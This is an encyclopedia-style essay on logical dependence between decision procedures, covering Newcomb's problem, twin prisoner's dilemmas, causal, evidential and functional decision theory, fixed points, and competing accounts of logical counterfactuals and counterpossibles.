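# Logical dependence between decision procedures, and the fixed-point accounts of it

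## Choosing when another computation can predict the choice

In decision theory, logical dependence is a relation between two computations in which the output of one varies with the output of the other for mathematical rather than causal reasons. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6288 and 1048 and neither malfunctions, both will show 7336, though no signal passes between them. The relation matters for choice because a choice can also be the output of a computation. An agent that decides by running a procedure shares that procedure with any exact copy of itself. A predictor is a process that settles part of the agent's situation by working out what the agent will choose, so it has to work out what the procedure returns. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should consider such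 connections when it chooses. Those in favor have tried to define the connections exactly, often using the mathematical idea of a fixed point.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes hold.

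Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs an act by what it is evidence for. An EDT agent works out how much money it should expect given that it one-boxes, and then does the same for two-boxing:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs an act by its effects. In Newcomb's problem, neither act affects whether the opaque box is full, so a CDT agent uses the same probability *p* that it is full when evaluating either act. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. A good predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent typically leaves with only $1,000.

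In 1974, Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's review of letters about the puzzle from readers of *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or held that the set-up or the predictor was impossible. Many of the one-boxers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this was too simple, because two-boxers fully expect to end up with $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

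Nozick objected to the evidential calculation with the case of a man who knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. One of them carried a dominant gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. Becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so by the evidential calculation he should play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's choice of career does not change who his father was. A one-boxer therefore has to explain why the forecast should count in Newcomb's problem when the gene should not count here. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing a similar medical case, answer that a predictor models the agent's decision and a disease does not. Their functional decision theory (FDT) accordingly evaluates an act by what depends on the output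 of the agent's decision function.

Two-boxers have to explain why their rational agents end up poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply, that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. An agent that sees the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but once the prediction has been made, taking both boxes is the rational act. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor pays for the act it foresees, however the agent reasons its way to it, and so does not reward agents for following a particular theory. That seems right, but it shows only that the problem is not rigged. The two sides still disagree about whether the contents of the box depend on the act in a sense that ought to guide choice.

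### Two runs of one program

The same conflict arises in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no boxes or unusually accurate forecaster. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players are runs of the same deterministic program on the same input, and the program has this information. (Philosophers usually use the example of psychological twins.) Both runs must act the same way, so the two cells in which the players act differently cannot occur. Each player gets 3 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so an EDT agent cooperates.

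A CDT agent reasons as it did about the boxes. Let *p* be the probability that the other run cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, which is more for every *p*. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) goes through this calculation with slightly different payoffs and locates the error in its first step, where the CDT agent holds the other player's act constant while varying its own, because neither act causes the other. But the two acts are logically connected, so some of the outcomes the agent compares are impossible. The paper accepts that if a programmer could alter one of the copies after the copying and before the play, reprogramming that copy to defect would be right, since the other copy would stay as it was. Its objection applies to an agent that decides from within the game, against an opponent that is certain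 to decide the same way.

The argument does not require exact copies. Suppose the other player matches the agent's act with probability *q*, whichever act that is. By the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is worth more when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold is far lower in Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis put it at (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 50.05%, and the two theories disagree whenever the predictor is more accurate than that.

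Lewis's main point was that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same problem. Newcomb's problem needs only a process that the agent cannot affect, whose outcome would warrant a prediction of the agent's choice, and on which the million depends. The prediction need not come first, and nobody has to make one. The simplest such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be another person in the same position, who may be a poor replica but still good enough, and in that case the predictor is the other prisoner. Lewis would take the thousand in Newcomb's problem and defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however certain he was that the two players would decide alike.

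Lewis would accept the facts of the case, including that the two runs get either 3 each or 1 each. But he thinks the agent should ask what it would gain by defecting, given whatever the other run is going to do, rather than compare those two outcomes.

### Not knowing one's own output

An agent that is a program can have a complete copy of its own source code. If the program is deterministic, its code and input determine what it will return, but the agent may not know the result because it has not finished running. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of things one already believes.

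Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the output of a known program that halts. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet. If a given program halts on a given input with the output "cooperate", that fact is a theorem of arithmetic, though its proof may be as long as the run itself. So an ideal Bayesian reasoner with its own source code should already know what it is going to do.

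Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, show with a bet what goes missing. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Standard theory has a single piece of advice, which is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, and in all likelihood nobody can carry it out. Somebody who cannot predict the digit better than chance would sensibly value the first option at one half and take the 0.6, but that means giving probability 1/2 to a statement that is either a theorem or the negation of one. A theory of logical uncertainty has to say which such probabilities are reasonable. (Logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit, are one attempt.)

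Certainty about its own choice causes a different problem for an agent that is still choosing. The probability of B given A is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it will not do A, this is 0/0, and the evidential value of A is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that starts out certain that it will two-box has no defined value for one-boxing to compare with two-boxing, so it two-boxes. An agent that starts out certain that it will one-box does so for an equally poor reason.

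If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will choose, none of its options has probability zero, but it can still evaluate them badly. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is nearly sure to take the worse of its options and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had disturbed its circuits. If it supposes that it takes the better option, it concludes that it must be damaged and would pay a good deal to be reset. The agent wanted to know what taking the better option would lead to. The probability it uses is well defined, but describes how it might come to take that option.

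### Fixed points

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. The function that halves a number and adds 3 turns 10 into 8 but returns 6 unchanged, so 6 is its fixed point. Some functions have no fixed point, such as adding 1 to a number, and others have several, such as squaring, which leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged.

The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", has the same structure. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let *v* be the sentence's value. Then *v* must equal 1 − *v*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Demski and Garrabrant give a practical counterpart. A mapmaker has to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map is accurate, because the road is a function of the map and that function has no fixed point.

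Agents that predict one another can easily get into an infinite regress. Suppose that each of two programs tries to find out what the other will do by running it. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever returns an output. We can avoid this regress by asking instead which pairs of outputs are consistent with each other. If the first program's output *a* is a function *f* of the second's output, and the second's output is a function *g* of the first's, then *a* must satisfy *a* = *f*(*g*(*a*)), which makes it a fixed point of the combined function.

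The number of solutions to the equation depends on the programs. If two players of the prisoner's dilemma each follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules, and the equation gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If the second player's rule is instead "cooperate if and only if the other defects", no pair of acts fits both rules.

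The second kind of trouble can arise when a single agent predicts its own choice. Oesterheld and his co-authors describe an offer with two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has a true belief about which option it will choose, and takes whichever option pays more given that belief. If it believes it will take the first, the second pays 1 and it takes that instead, but if it believes it will take the second, the second pays 0 and it takes the first. Either belief leads the agent to make that belief false, so no deterministic agent with perfect logical knowledge can choose optimally here.

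Game theorists usually handle the corresponding problem between players by letting them randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who could foresee each other's definite moves would face a contradiction like the liar paradox. If each plays every move with probability 1/3, both can know the other's probabilities and neither gains by changing its own. This is a Nash equilibrium, a fixed point of the function that takes each player's strategy to the best replies to it. (The liar's equation also has a solution, *v* = 1/2, once intermediate values are allowed.) Demski and Garrabrant point out that this remedy assumes the players know what the world looks like, without explaining how they could have learned it.

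### The two open questions

Newcomb himself suggested a variant of his problem that shows why logical dependence is hard to define. The predictor writes down a term for a whole number, and the agent gets the million only if the number is prime. Nozick answered, in the material that Gardner printed, that nobody has to think the choice makes a number prime. Someone who believes that the choice affects the past can hold that it affects which term the predictor wrote, without affecting which numbers are prime. But if the agent is a program, what it returns is also a mathematical fact, as fixed as the primality of 7. A definition of logical dependence therefore has to explain in what sense a prediction varies with an output that cannot itself vary.

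It is also unclear how an agent should reason about options it will not take. A program that cooperates with its copy for good reason must have calculated that defecting would have brought it 1, not 5. But the program is deterministic and cooperates on that input, so its defecting there would contradict arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to construct a situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something other than what it actually does, and they conclude that no satisfactory theory of this exists yet.

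## What it means for two computations to depend on each other

A definition of logical dependence has to separate the connections that should matter to a choosing agent from those that should not. Four cases bring out the differences between the definitions on offer:

- Identical calculators: two calculators of the same model both add 6288 and 1048.
- The copy: an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against another run of its own program.
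- The different program: the agent plays against a program whose code is unlike its own but which returns the same output on every input.
- The gene reader: a Newcomb predictor ignores how the agent reasons. It tests for a gene whose carriers usually one-box, and fills the opaque box if it finds the gene.

In all four cases, one output is evidence about the other, but neither causes the other. Defenders of logical dependence generally want it to hold for the calculators and the copy but not for the gene reader. An agent that one-boxed to have the right gene would be reasoning like the son in Nozick's example, who gives up scholarship to avoid having inherited a fatal gene. A definition should also give dependence a direction, if possible. Evidence runs in both directions, but an agent in Newcomb's problem wants to treat the prediction as depending on the choice and not the other way round.

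### A shared function

Yudkowsky and Soares call their version subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein add that implementations of the same function have identical results "even counterfactually".

Two calculators can agree on a sum without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens on different sides of the universe could each have discovered arithmetic and built a calculator, and the two machines would still agree. Coincidence, however, is not enough for dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

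Errors weaken the dependence without removing it. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, though a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit and caused an error. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an imperfect predictor in the same way, so that the prediction must match the act except where the predictor has made a mistake.

The identical calculators and the copy clearly satisfy this definition. Whether the different program does depends on what a function is. In mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so two programs that always agree compute the same one. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an agent's decision function as a collection of rules and methods for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, which sounds more like a particular procedure. Quicksort and bubble sort, for example, order a list by different methods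 but always give the same result, so they share a function only if the method does not matter.

The gene reader does not compute the agent's function, so its prediction does not depend on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an ordinary Newcomb predictor contains an accurate representation of the agent's decision function without literally implementing it. The definition of dependence therefore has to cover representing a function as well as computing one.

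On a literal reading of the definition, each machine depends on the function, but neither depends on the other. The prediction therefore does not depend on the act, though both depend on the function, whose output the agent treats as what it is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares need a broader notion when they say that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Their example is a scribe who writes down whatever the calculator in Paris displays. The scribe need not do any addition, but would have written something else if the display had been different. This counterfactual test does give dependence a direction, but applying it to the sum itself means supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something else.

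One can also dispute whether explanation runs from function to machine. Engineers build calculators to add, so it makes some sense to say that addition explains what a calculator displays. But evolution did not build brains to a mathematical specification, so a sceptic can say that a brain's behaviour determines which function describes it, rather than the reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what a function is, and say they introduce it only to simplify the exposition. But if the function is only a convenience, so is the direction it supplies, which leaves a symmetric relation between two machines.

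### Which algorithm a machine runs

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no fact settles which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that differs from ours only in printing a minus sign when ours doesn't and omitting it when ours does. For 6288 + 1048 it shows −7336. If the people there use the minus sign as we do, the calculator runs a different algorithm from ours, one that adds and then negates. If they write the sign in front of positive numbers, it runs our algorithm in another notation. The circuits are the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that even a predictor that simulates the agent runs the agent's algorithm only under some interpretations of its symbols. Functional decision theory would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another.

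Existing theories of computation do not obviously help. Most of them require a mapping from physical states to computational states, and there are usually many such mappings, so one object runs many algorithms at once. In MacAskill's example, if some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too.

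The foreign calculator seems to me the easier of the two to answer.

Anyone who knows that ours shows 7336 can work out that the other shows −7336, whatever the people there mean by the minus sign. Likewise, an agent only needs to know how the predictor's output corresponds to its own, even if the prediction is written in another notation.

Pragmatic FDT, a 2026 variant of the theory, builds this reply into its decision rule. It uses isomorphism, a relabelling that turns one system's input-output behaviour into the other's, instead of the test of whether two algorithms are the same. Let *f* be the agent's map from inputs to outputs and *g* the other system's. An invertible relabelling φ pairs the inputs of one system with the inputs of the other, and does the same for outputs. The systems are isomorphic under φ if *g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x* that φ covers. For the two calculators,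 φ leaves the inputs unchanged and flips the sign of the outputs. φ only needs to cover the behaviour that matters to the decision.

The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth. This is the baseline.
2. It searches for likely isomorphisms between its own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each φ, it finds the input-output map that would do best if choosing that map also set the other system's map to match. It gives this outcome the probability *p* that φ holds, and assumes with probability 1 − *p* that the other system behaves as in the baseline.
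4. It adopts the best map it has found if that map beats the baseline, and otherwise follows CDT.

An agent hardly needs to check two runs of the same code for isomorphism, except for hardware faults and similar problems. If the code differs, the agent can run both programs on a wide range of inputs and look for one on which they diverge. This test doesn't compare the programs' methods, so a program that works differently from the agent can still qualify. The gene reader does not qualify, because the gene stays the same when we give one agent many different problems, whereas a faithful simulation's answers change along with the agent's. The agent therefore falls back on CDT and takes both boxes. The economy does not qualify either, because nobody knows of a relabelling of it that an agent could use.

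This answers the practical worry better than the philosophical one. For a single input, some relabelling always makes the two outputs match. If the agent one-boxes today and a coin has landed heads, for example, "heads" can stand for "one-box". An isomorphism is more than a choice of labels only if the two systems agree over many inputs, and the agent still has to infer from those inputs what the other system does on the present one.

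The comparison with the baseline also has a flaw. In Newcomb's problem, let *c* be the probability of a full box that the agent uses for the baseline. Two-boxing is then worth *c* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *c* × $1,000,000, so it is better only if *p*(1 − *c*) exceeds 0.001. With *c* = 1/2, the agent one-boxes whenever *p* is above 0.002. But an agent that is sure the box is full because it expects to one-box has a baseline of $1,001,000, so it takes both boxes. The agent could avoid this by evaluating both acts on the assumption that φ holds with probability *p*. It would then one-box whenever *p* exceeds 0.001.

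An isomorphism has no direction, because φ has an inverse. Pragmatic FDT gets a direction from the agent's point of view, by having the agent treat its own map as the one it sets. A copy of the agent does the same, so each treats the other's map as depending on its own.

### Cruder predictors

Many possible predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. MacAskill suggests one that relies on Scots tending to one-box and the English tending to two-box, and another that knows how the agent has acted before. Either can pose a Newcomb problem if it predicts better than chance. He argues that, on the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between such a prediction and the agent's choice as merely statistical and so recommends two-boxing, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting the theory.

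The predictor that relies on past behaviour is closer to a shared function than it looks. Suppose it has watched the agent play 100 times and fills the box if the agent one-boxed in more than half of those games. It has no model of the agent, but the earlier choices came from the procedure that the agent is running now, and they caused the prediction. If that procedure returns the same act every time, the agent gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. (If it can vary its act over a long series of such games, it does better still by one-boxing slightly more than half the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,500.)

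Nationality is different, because the output of the agent's procedure will not change it. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. That will not persuade anyone who agrees with Nozick about the son, because they already think the source of a correlation matters.

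MacAskill's other objection is that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a mere regularity. He imagines a physical process S that disposes people to one-box and also tends, without any predictor, to put money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. If the money instead arrives because somebody inspects S and rewards the people whom S will lead to one-box, he says, an FDT adherent would presumably one-box, but it seems arbitrary that a person's involvement should matter so much. He then imagines S itself gradually becoming more complicated and more like a predictor. At some point FDT's advice has to switch to one-boxing, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could have that effect.

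An adherent need not one-box just because a person inspects S. Inspecting S amounts to modelling the decision only if S is detailed enough to work out what the agent will conclude. The gene reader could also be a person, but detecting a gene is not modelling a decision, whether a person or a blood test does it.

Any theory that maximises expected value has sharp switches in its advice. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a small change can reverse the advice, but this is harmless because the acts are worth almost the same. Pragmatic FDT works this way in the gradual series if *p* falls gradually as predictors get cruder. In the argument for pragmatic FDT, the agent two-boxes against the predictor that goes by nationality, usually two-boxes against a person with good instincts, and one-boxes against a simulator. (An agent that could tell whether it was inside the simulation would one-box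 there and two-box outside.) But the verdict about the person with good instincts does not follow from the rule at Newcomb's usual stakes. Even a 1% chance of an isomorphism would make one-boxing better, unless the agent was already nearly sure that the box was full.

This defence also works only while the agent is uncertain, because a given isomorphism either holds or does not. If the agent knew exactly how every system in the series worked, *p* would be 0 up to some point and 1 after it, so the value of one-boxing would jump. To avoid that, dependence itself would have to come in degrees, and perhaps it does. Suppose that one Scot in ten, including the agent, grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that the tale partly explains the agent's decision. If the agent had decided otherwise, the others who grew up with the tale might have done so too, which would slightly shift the statistics that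 the predictor uses. But neither a shared function nor an isomorphism measures this partial connection.

### A graph of logical facts

In *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), Vivek Hebbar tries to define a direction for logical dependence. Hebbar thinks some logical facts cause others. In Newcomb's problem, the fact that the agent's algorithm one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the box, not the other way round. Hebbar proposes to define this relation with the tools of ordinary causal graphs, which join variables by arrows. The arrows imply which variables are independent of each other given the values of certain others. We can recover much of the graph by checking these independences in a probability distribution.

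Probabilities can reveal the direction of a dependence. Suppose we assign two unrelated programs, A and B, a probability of 1/2 each of cooperating, and a third program, C, runs both and outputs whether both cooperated. Learning only A's output would not change the probability that B cooperates. If we learn that C's output is "no", three equally likely combinations remain, and B cooperates in one of them, so the probability that B cooperates falls to 1/3. If we also learn that A cooperated, it falls to 0. A and B were independent until we learned C's output. This pattern indicates that the arrows run from A and B into C.

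A choice and a prediction alone do not show such a pattern, because their joint distribution fits an arrow in either direction. A third variable can reveal the direction. Suppose the predictor sometimes runs out of time and then leaves the box empty. Whether it runs out of time is independent of the choice, but the two become dependent once we learn that the box is empty, so the arrows point into the prediction. Hebbar accepts that several graphs can fit one distribution, but expects real graphs to be rich enough that some dependence will usually reveal the direction.

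Before anyone has worked out the sum, the displays of the two identical calculators depend on each other, and the natural graph has an arrow from the arithmetical fact to each display. The case of the copy is similar. In the case of the different program, dependence varies with what the agent has noticed. If the agent does not suspect that the two programs always agree, it may assign their outputs independent probabilities, and its graph will not connect them.

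The graph can include the gene, with an arrow from the gene to the choice. The two are then connected, but the gene does not depend on the choice, so an agent that considers only what lies downstream of its choice will ignore the gene. This treatment is attractive because it does not deny the correlation. Hebbar takes no position on the similar case of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, partly because it is unclear whether the agent is supposed to know its own algorithm.

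The method fails for facts the agent already knows. If A has probability 1, then P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) × P(B), so A is independent of everything. Once the agent knows both displays, its probabilities no longer show any dependence between them. Hebbar suggests rewinding to a state in which the agent did not know the fact, perhaps an earlier step of a logical inductor, but does not specify how to do this in general. The procedure also starts from an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent checks against its probabilities and revises. Hebbar acknowledges that a proper formalisation would do without the guess.

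### Proofs that share steps

Hebbar's other suggestion avoids the problem of known facts by using the lengths of proofs instead of probabilities. It starts from the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is *K*(*x*) + *K*(*y*) − *K*(*x*, *y*), the length saved by printing both with one program. Similarly, two propositions depend on each other if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate shortest proofs put together. Loosely, a proof of one helps prove the other. Learning that a theorem is true does not change the length of its proofs, so the agent does not have to forget the theorems it knows.

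One addition proves what both identical calculators display. For the copy, a proof of the agent's output can follow the run step by step, and proving the other run's output then only requires noting that it has the same code and input. The case of the different program is more complicated. Suppose that proofs of the two outputs take *m* and *n* steps, and that a proof that the programs always agree takes *e* steps. Proving one output and using the agreement to derive the other shortens the total proof only if *e* is less than the larger of *m* and *n*. Two sorting methods could therefore depend on each other for a long list but not for a very short one. A usable definition would also need a threshold, since almost any two sums share at least the rules of addition.

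An agent can often be confident of a statement without a proof, so Hebbar would extend the measure to heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it. But heuristic arguments can also concern physical facts, so the problem with the gene reader returns. The argument that the agent will one-box and the argument that the box is full share structure, because both use the premise that the agent has the gene.

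Mutual information is symmetric in *x* and *y*, so it cannot exclude this case by direction. It can replace probabilities in testing whether two facts are independent, but finding the direction of the arrows still requires comparing three or more facts. Hebbar would want to check that the resulting graphs match intuitive judgements about logical causes.

A reader objected in the comments on *Operationalizing FDT* that shared proof structure captures only positive dependence. Probabilities also allow negative dependence, where P(A and B) is less than P(A) × P(B) and each statement makes the other less likely. The reply was that proofs have no counterpart to this, because a proof of A cannot make B harder to prove. Anyone can write the two proofs one after the other, which adds a few symbols at most.

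The reply is right about proof lengths, and the measure can still detect some connections that we would call negative. Suppose one program cooperates, and a second program runs it and does the opposite. The proof that the first cooperates and the proof that the second defects share the steps of the first program's run. But the length saved by sharing those steps does not show that the programs are opposed. To show that, we would need to know that the second would have cooperated if the first had defected. If arithmetic is consistent, it contains no proof that the first program defects, so there is no proof length to compare.

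## Supposing that a procedure returns an output it does not return

Under functional decision theory, an agent should compare the outputs its decision function might return, although the function can return only one of them. This becomes a problem in the theory's choice rule.

### The choice rule

An FDT agent starts with a probability distribution *P* over the variables that describe its situation, a graph *G* of which variables depend on which, and its observations *x*. One of the variables stands for the output of the FDT procedure itself when it runs on *P*, *G* and *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares give a rule that amounts to this:

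FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *V* is the value of the outcome and E is the expectation. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent does this once for each act and picks the act with the highest expected value. CDT can use the same operator, but it sets the variable for the physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction.

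In Newcomb's problem, FDT's graph has arrows from the procedure's output to both the act and the prediction. The opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the output is set to one-boxing and 1% likely if it is set to two-boxing, so FDT's expected values are the same as EDT's. The two theories differ if the predictor bases the prediction on a gene, because no arrow runs from the output to the gene.

FDT also differs from most theories in using an observation to determine which variable the agent sets, rather than to update the agent's probabilities. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Under FDT, an agent that sees two full boxes sets its procedure's output for that observation. If the output is one-boxing, the agent has a 99% chance of getting the million. If it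 is two-boxing, the agent will probably face an empty box. Assuming it takes both boxes when it sees an empty one, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent therefore leaves behind $1,000 that CDT and EDT would both take.

### An impossible supposition

If the procedure returns "one-box" on a given input, it does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose something impossible. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible, and the ones that concern mathematical or computational facts are logical counterfactuals. The objection to FDT has three premises:

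1. What a decision function returns on a given input is a necessary truth.
2. FDT's rule needs the probabilities of outcomes on the supposition that the function returns something else.
3. Nobody has a satisfactory account of such probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all three and call the missing account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its negation may well be contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mostly about how predictions of its own act would change.

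Mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, which weakens the comparison with them. An FDT agent that has thought through Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that it will one-box, but it still has to say what would happen if it two-boxed. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P equalled NP (roughly, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), the internet's cryptography would fail. That conditional would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP differ. So people can tell some good counterpossibles from bad ones, whether or not they can explain how.

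The standard semantics for counterfactuals cannot separate true conditionals from false ones when the supposition is impossible. It counts "if A were true, C would be true" as true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever C is. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of whales, which presumably could not have been fish. Under the standard semantics, it is true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also true that they would behave just as they do.

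Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gets the same result from mathematical practice. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if it two-boxed, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

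### Drawing the logical facts as a graph

Soares and Fallenstein examine whether a graph can limit what follows from the supposition. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the causal graph, each act has an arrow to the agent's payoff, but there is no arrow between the two acts. The logical graph adds a node for the algorithm, A(), with arrows to both acts. The agent sets A() to each act in turn, carries the change through the graph, and returns the act with the highest expected payoff. Setting A() to "cooperate" gives 2 and "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

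The operation produces no contradiction because it removes the links to A() from whatever determines its value. The program's code and the rules of arithmetic stay the same, and the graph does not show that the new value of A() conflicts with them.

Building the graph is difficult. CDT has a milder version of this problem because it needs a single node for the agent's act, while an agent is a collection of transistors that may be spread over several machines. A logical graph also has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them, and show that two processes run the same algorithm even if one program is disguised or written in another language.

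Finding exact copies of the agent's procedure would still not be enough to draw the right graph. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that 80% of the time does what the agent does, and otherwise does the opposite. That graph needs arrows into the opponent's act from both A() and a random variable. With both arrows, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. If the graph leaves out the arrow from A(), the agent defects.

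It is also unclear how a change to one logical node should spread to others. The change affects an algorithm that explicitly calls A(). But some algorithms correlate with the agent's algorithm without referring to it, and some agents act on a rough model of what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for these cases.

The advice can depend even on how detailed the graph is, among graphs that all fit the facts. Suppose a predictor runs the agent's program but stops after 900 of its 1,000 steps, because the result is obvious by then. If the graph has one node for the whole program, setting that node changes the prediction, and the agent one-boxes. If the graph has a node for every step, the prediction depends on step 900, which is upstream of the final output, so setting the final output does not change the prediction, and the agent two-boxes.

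The graph is therefore a useful notation for logical counterfactuals but does not define them, because whoever draws the arrows must already know how one logical fact would change with another. FDT has the same gap, because its rule takes *G* as given. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates the probabilities as if it were true, but they do not know how to define one. Pearl has a method for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a counterpart for logical structure perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Hebbar's proposals for finding the arrows are attempts to supply one. Soares and Fallenstein, who also tried replacing the graph with a search for proofs, are not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

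### Whether the probabilities stay coherent

Schwarz argues that an impossible supposition also breaks the rules of probability. Suppose the agent's function *f* returns *a* on input *x*, and let *T* be the arithmetic that proves it. The agent now supposes that *f* returns *b* instead. It should presumably stay certain of *T*, since an agent unsure whether 0 = 1 cannot evaluate anything. So it assigns probability 1 to both *T* and "*f* returns *b*", and probability 0 to "*f* returns *a*". But *T* entails that *f* returns *a*, and a statement cannot be less probable than one that entails it, so these assignments do not form a probability distribution.

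FDT's Newcomb graph avoids this only because it has no variable for *T*. An agent with logical uncertainty already breaks the same rule for theorems it has not proved, but a further violation may still be serious, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. That theorem derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief, and Schwarz points out that it assumes that supposing an act leaves the probabilities coherent.

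Schwarz also asks what should stay fixed when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different act in the current problem. If this supposition also changes what FDT returns in another problem, FDT could recommend an act in the current problem because of the benefits of another act in the other problem.

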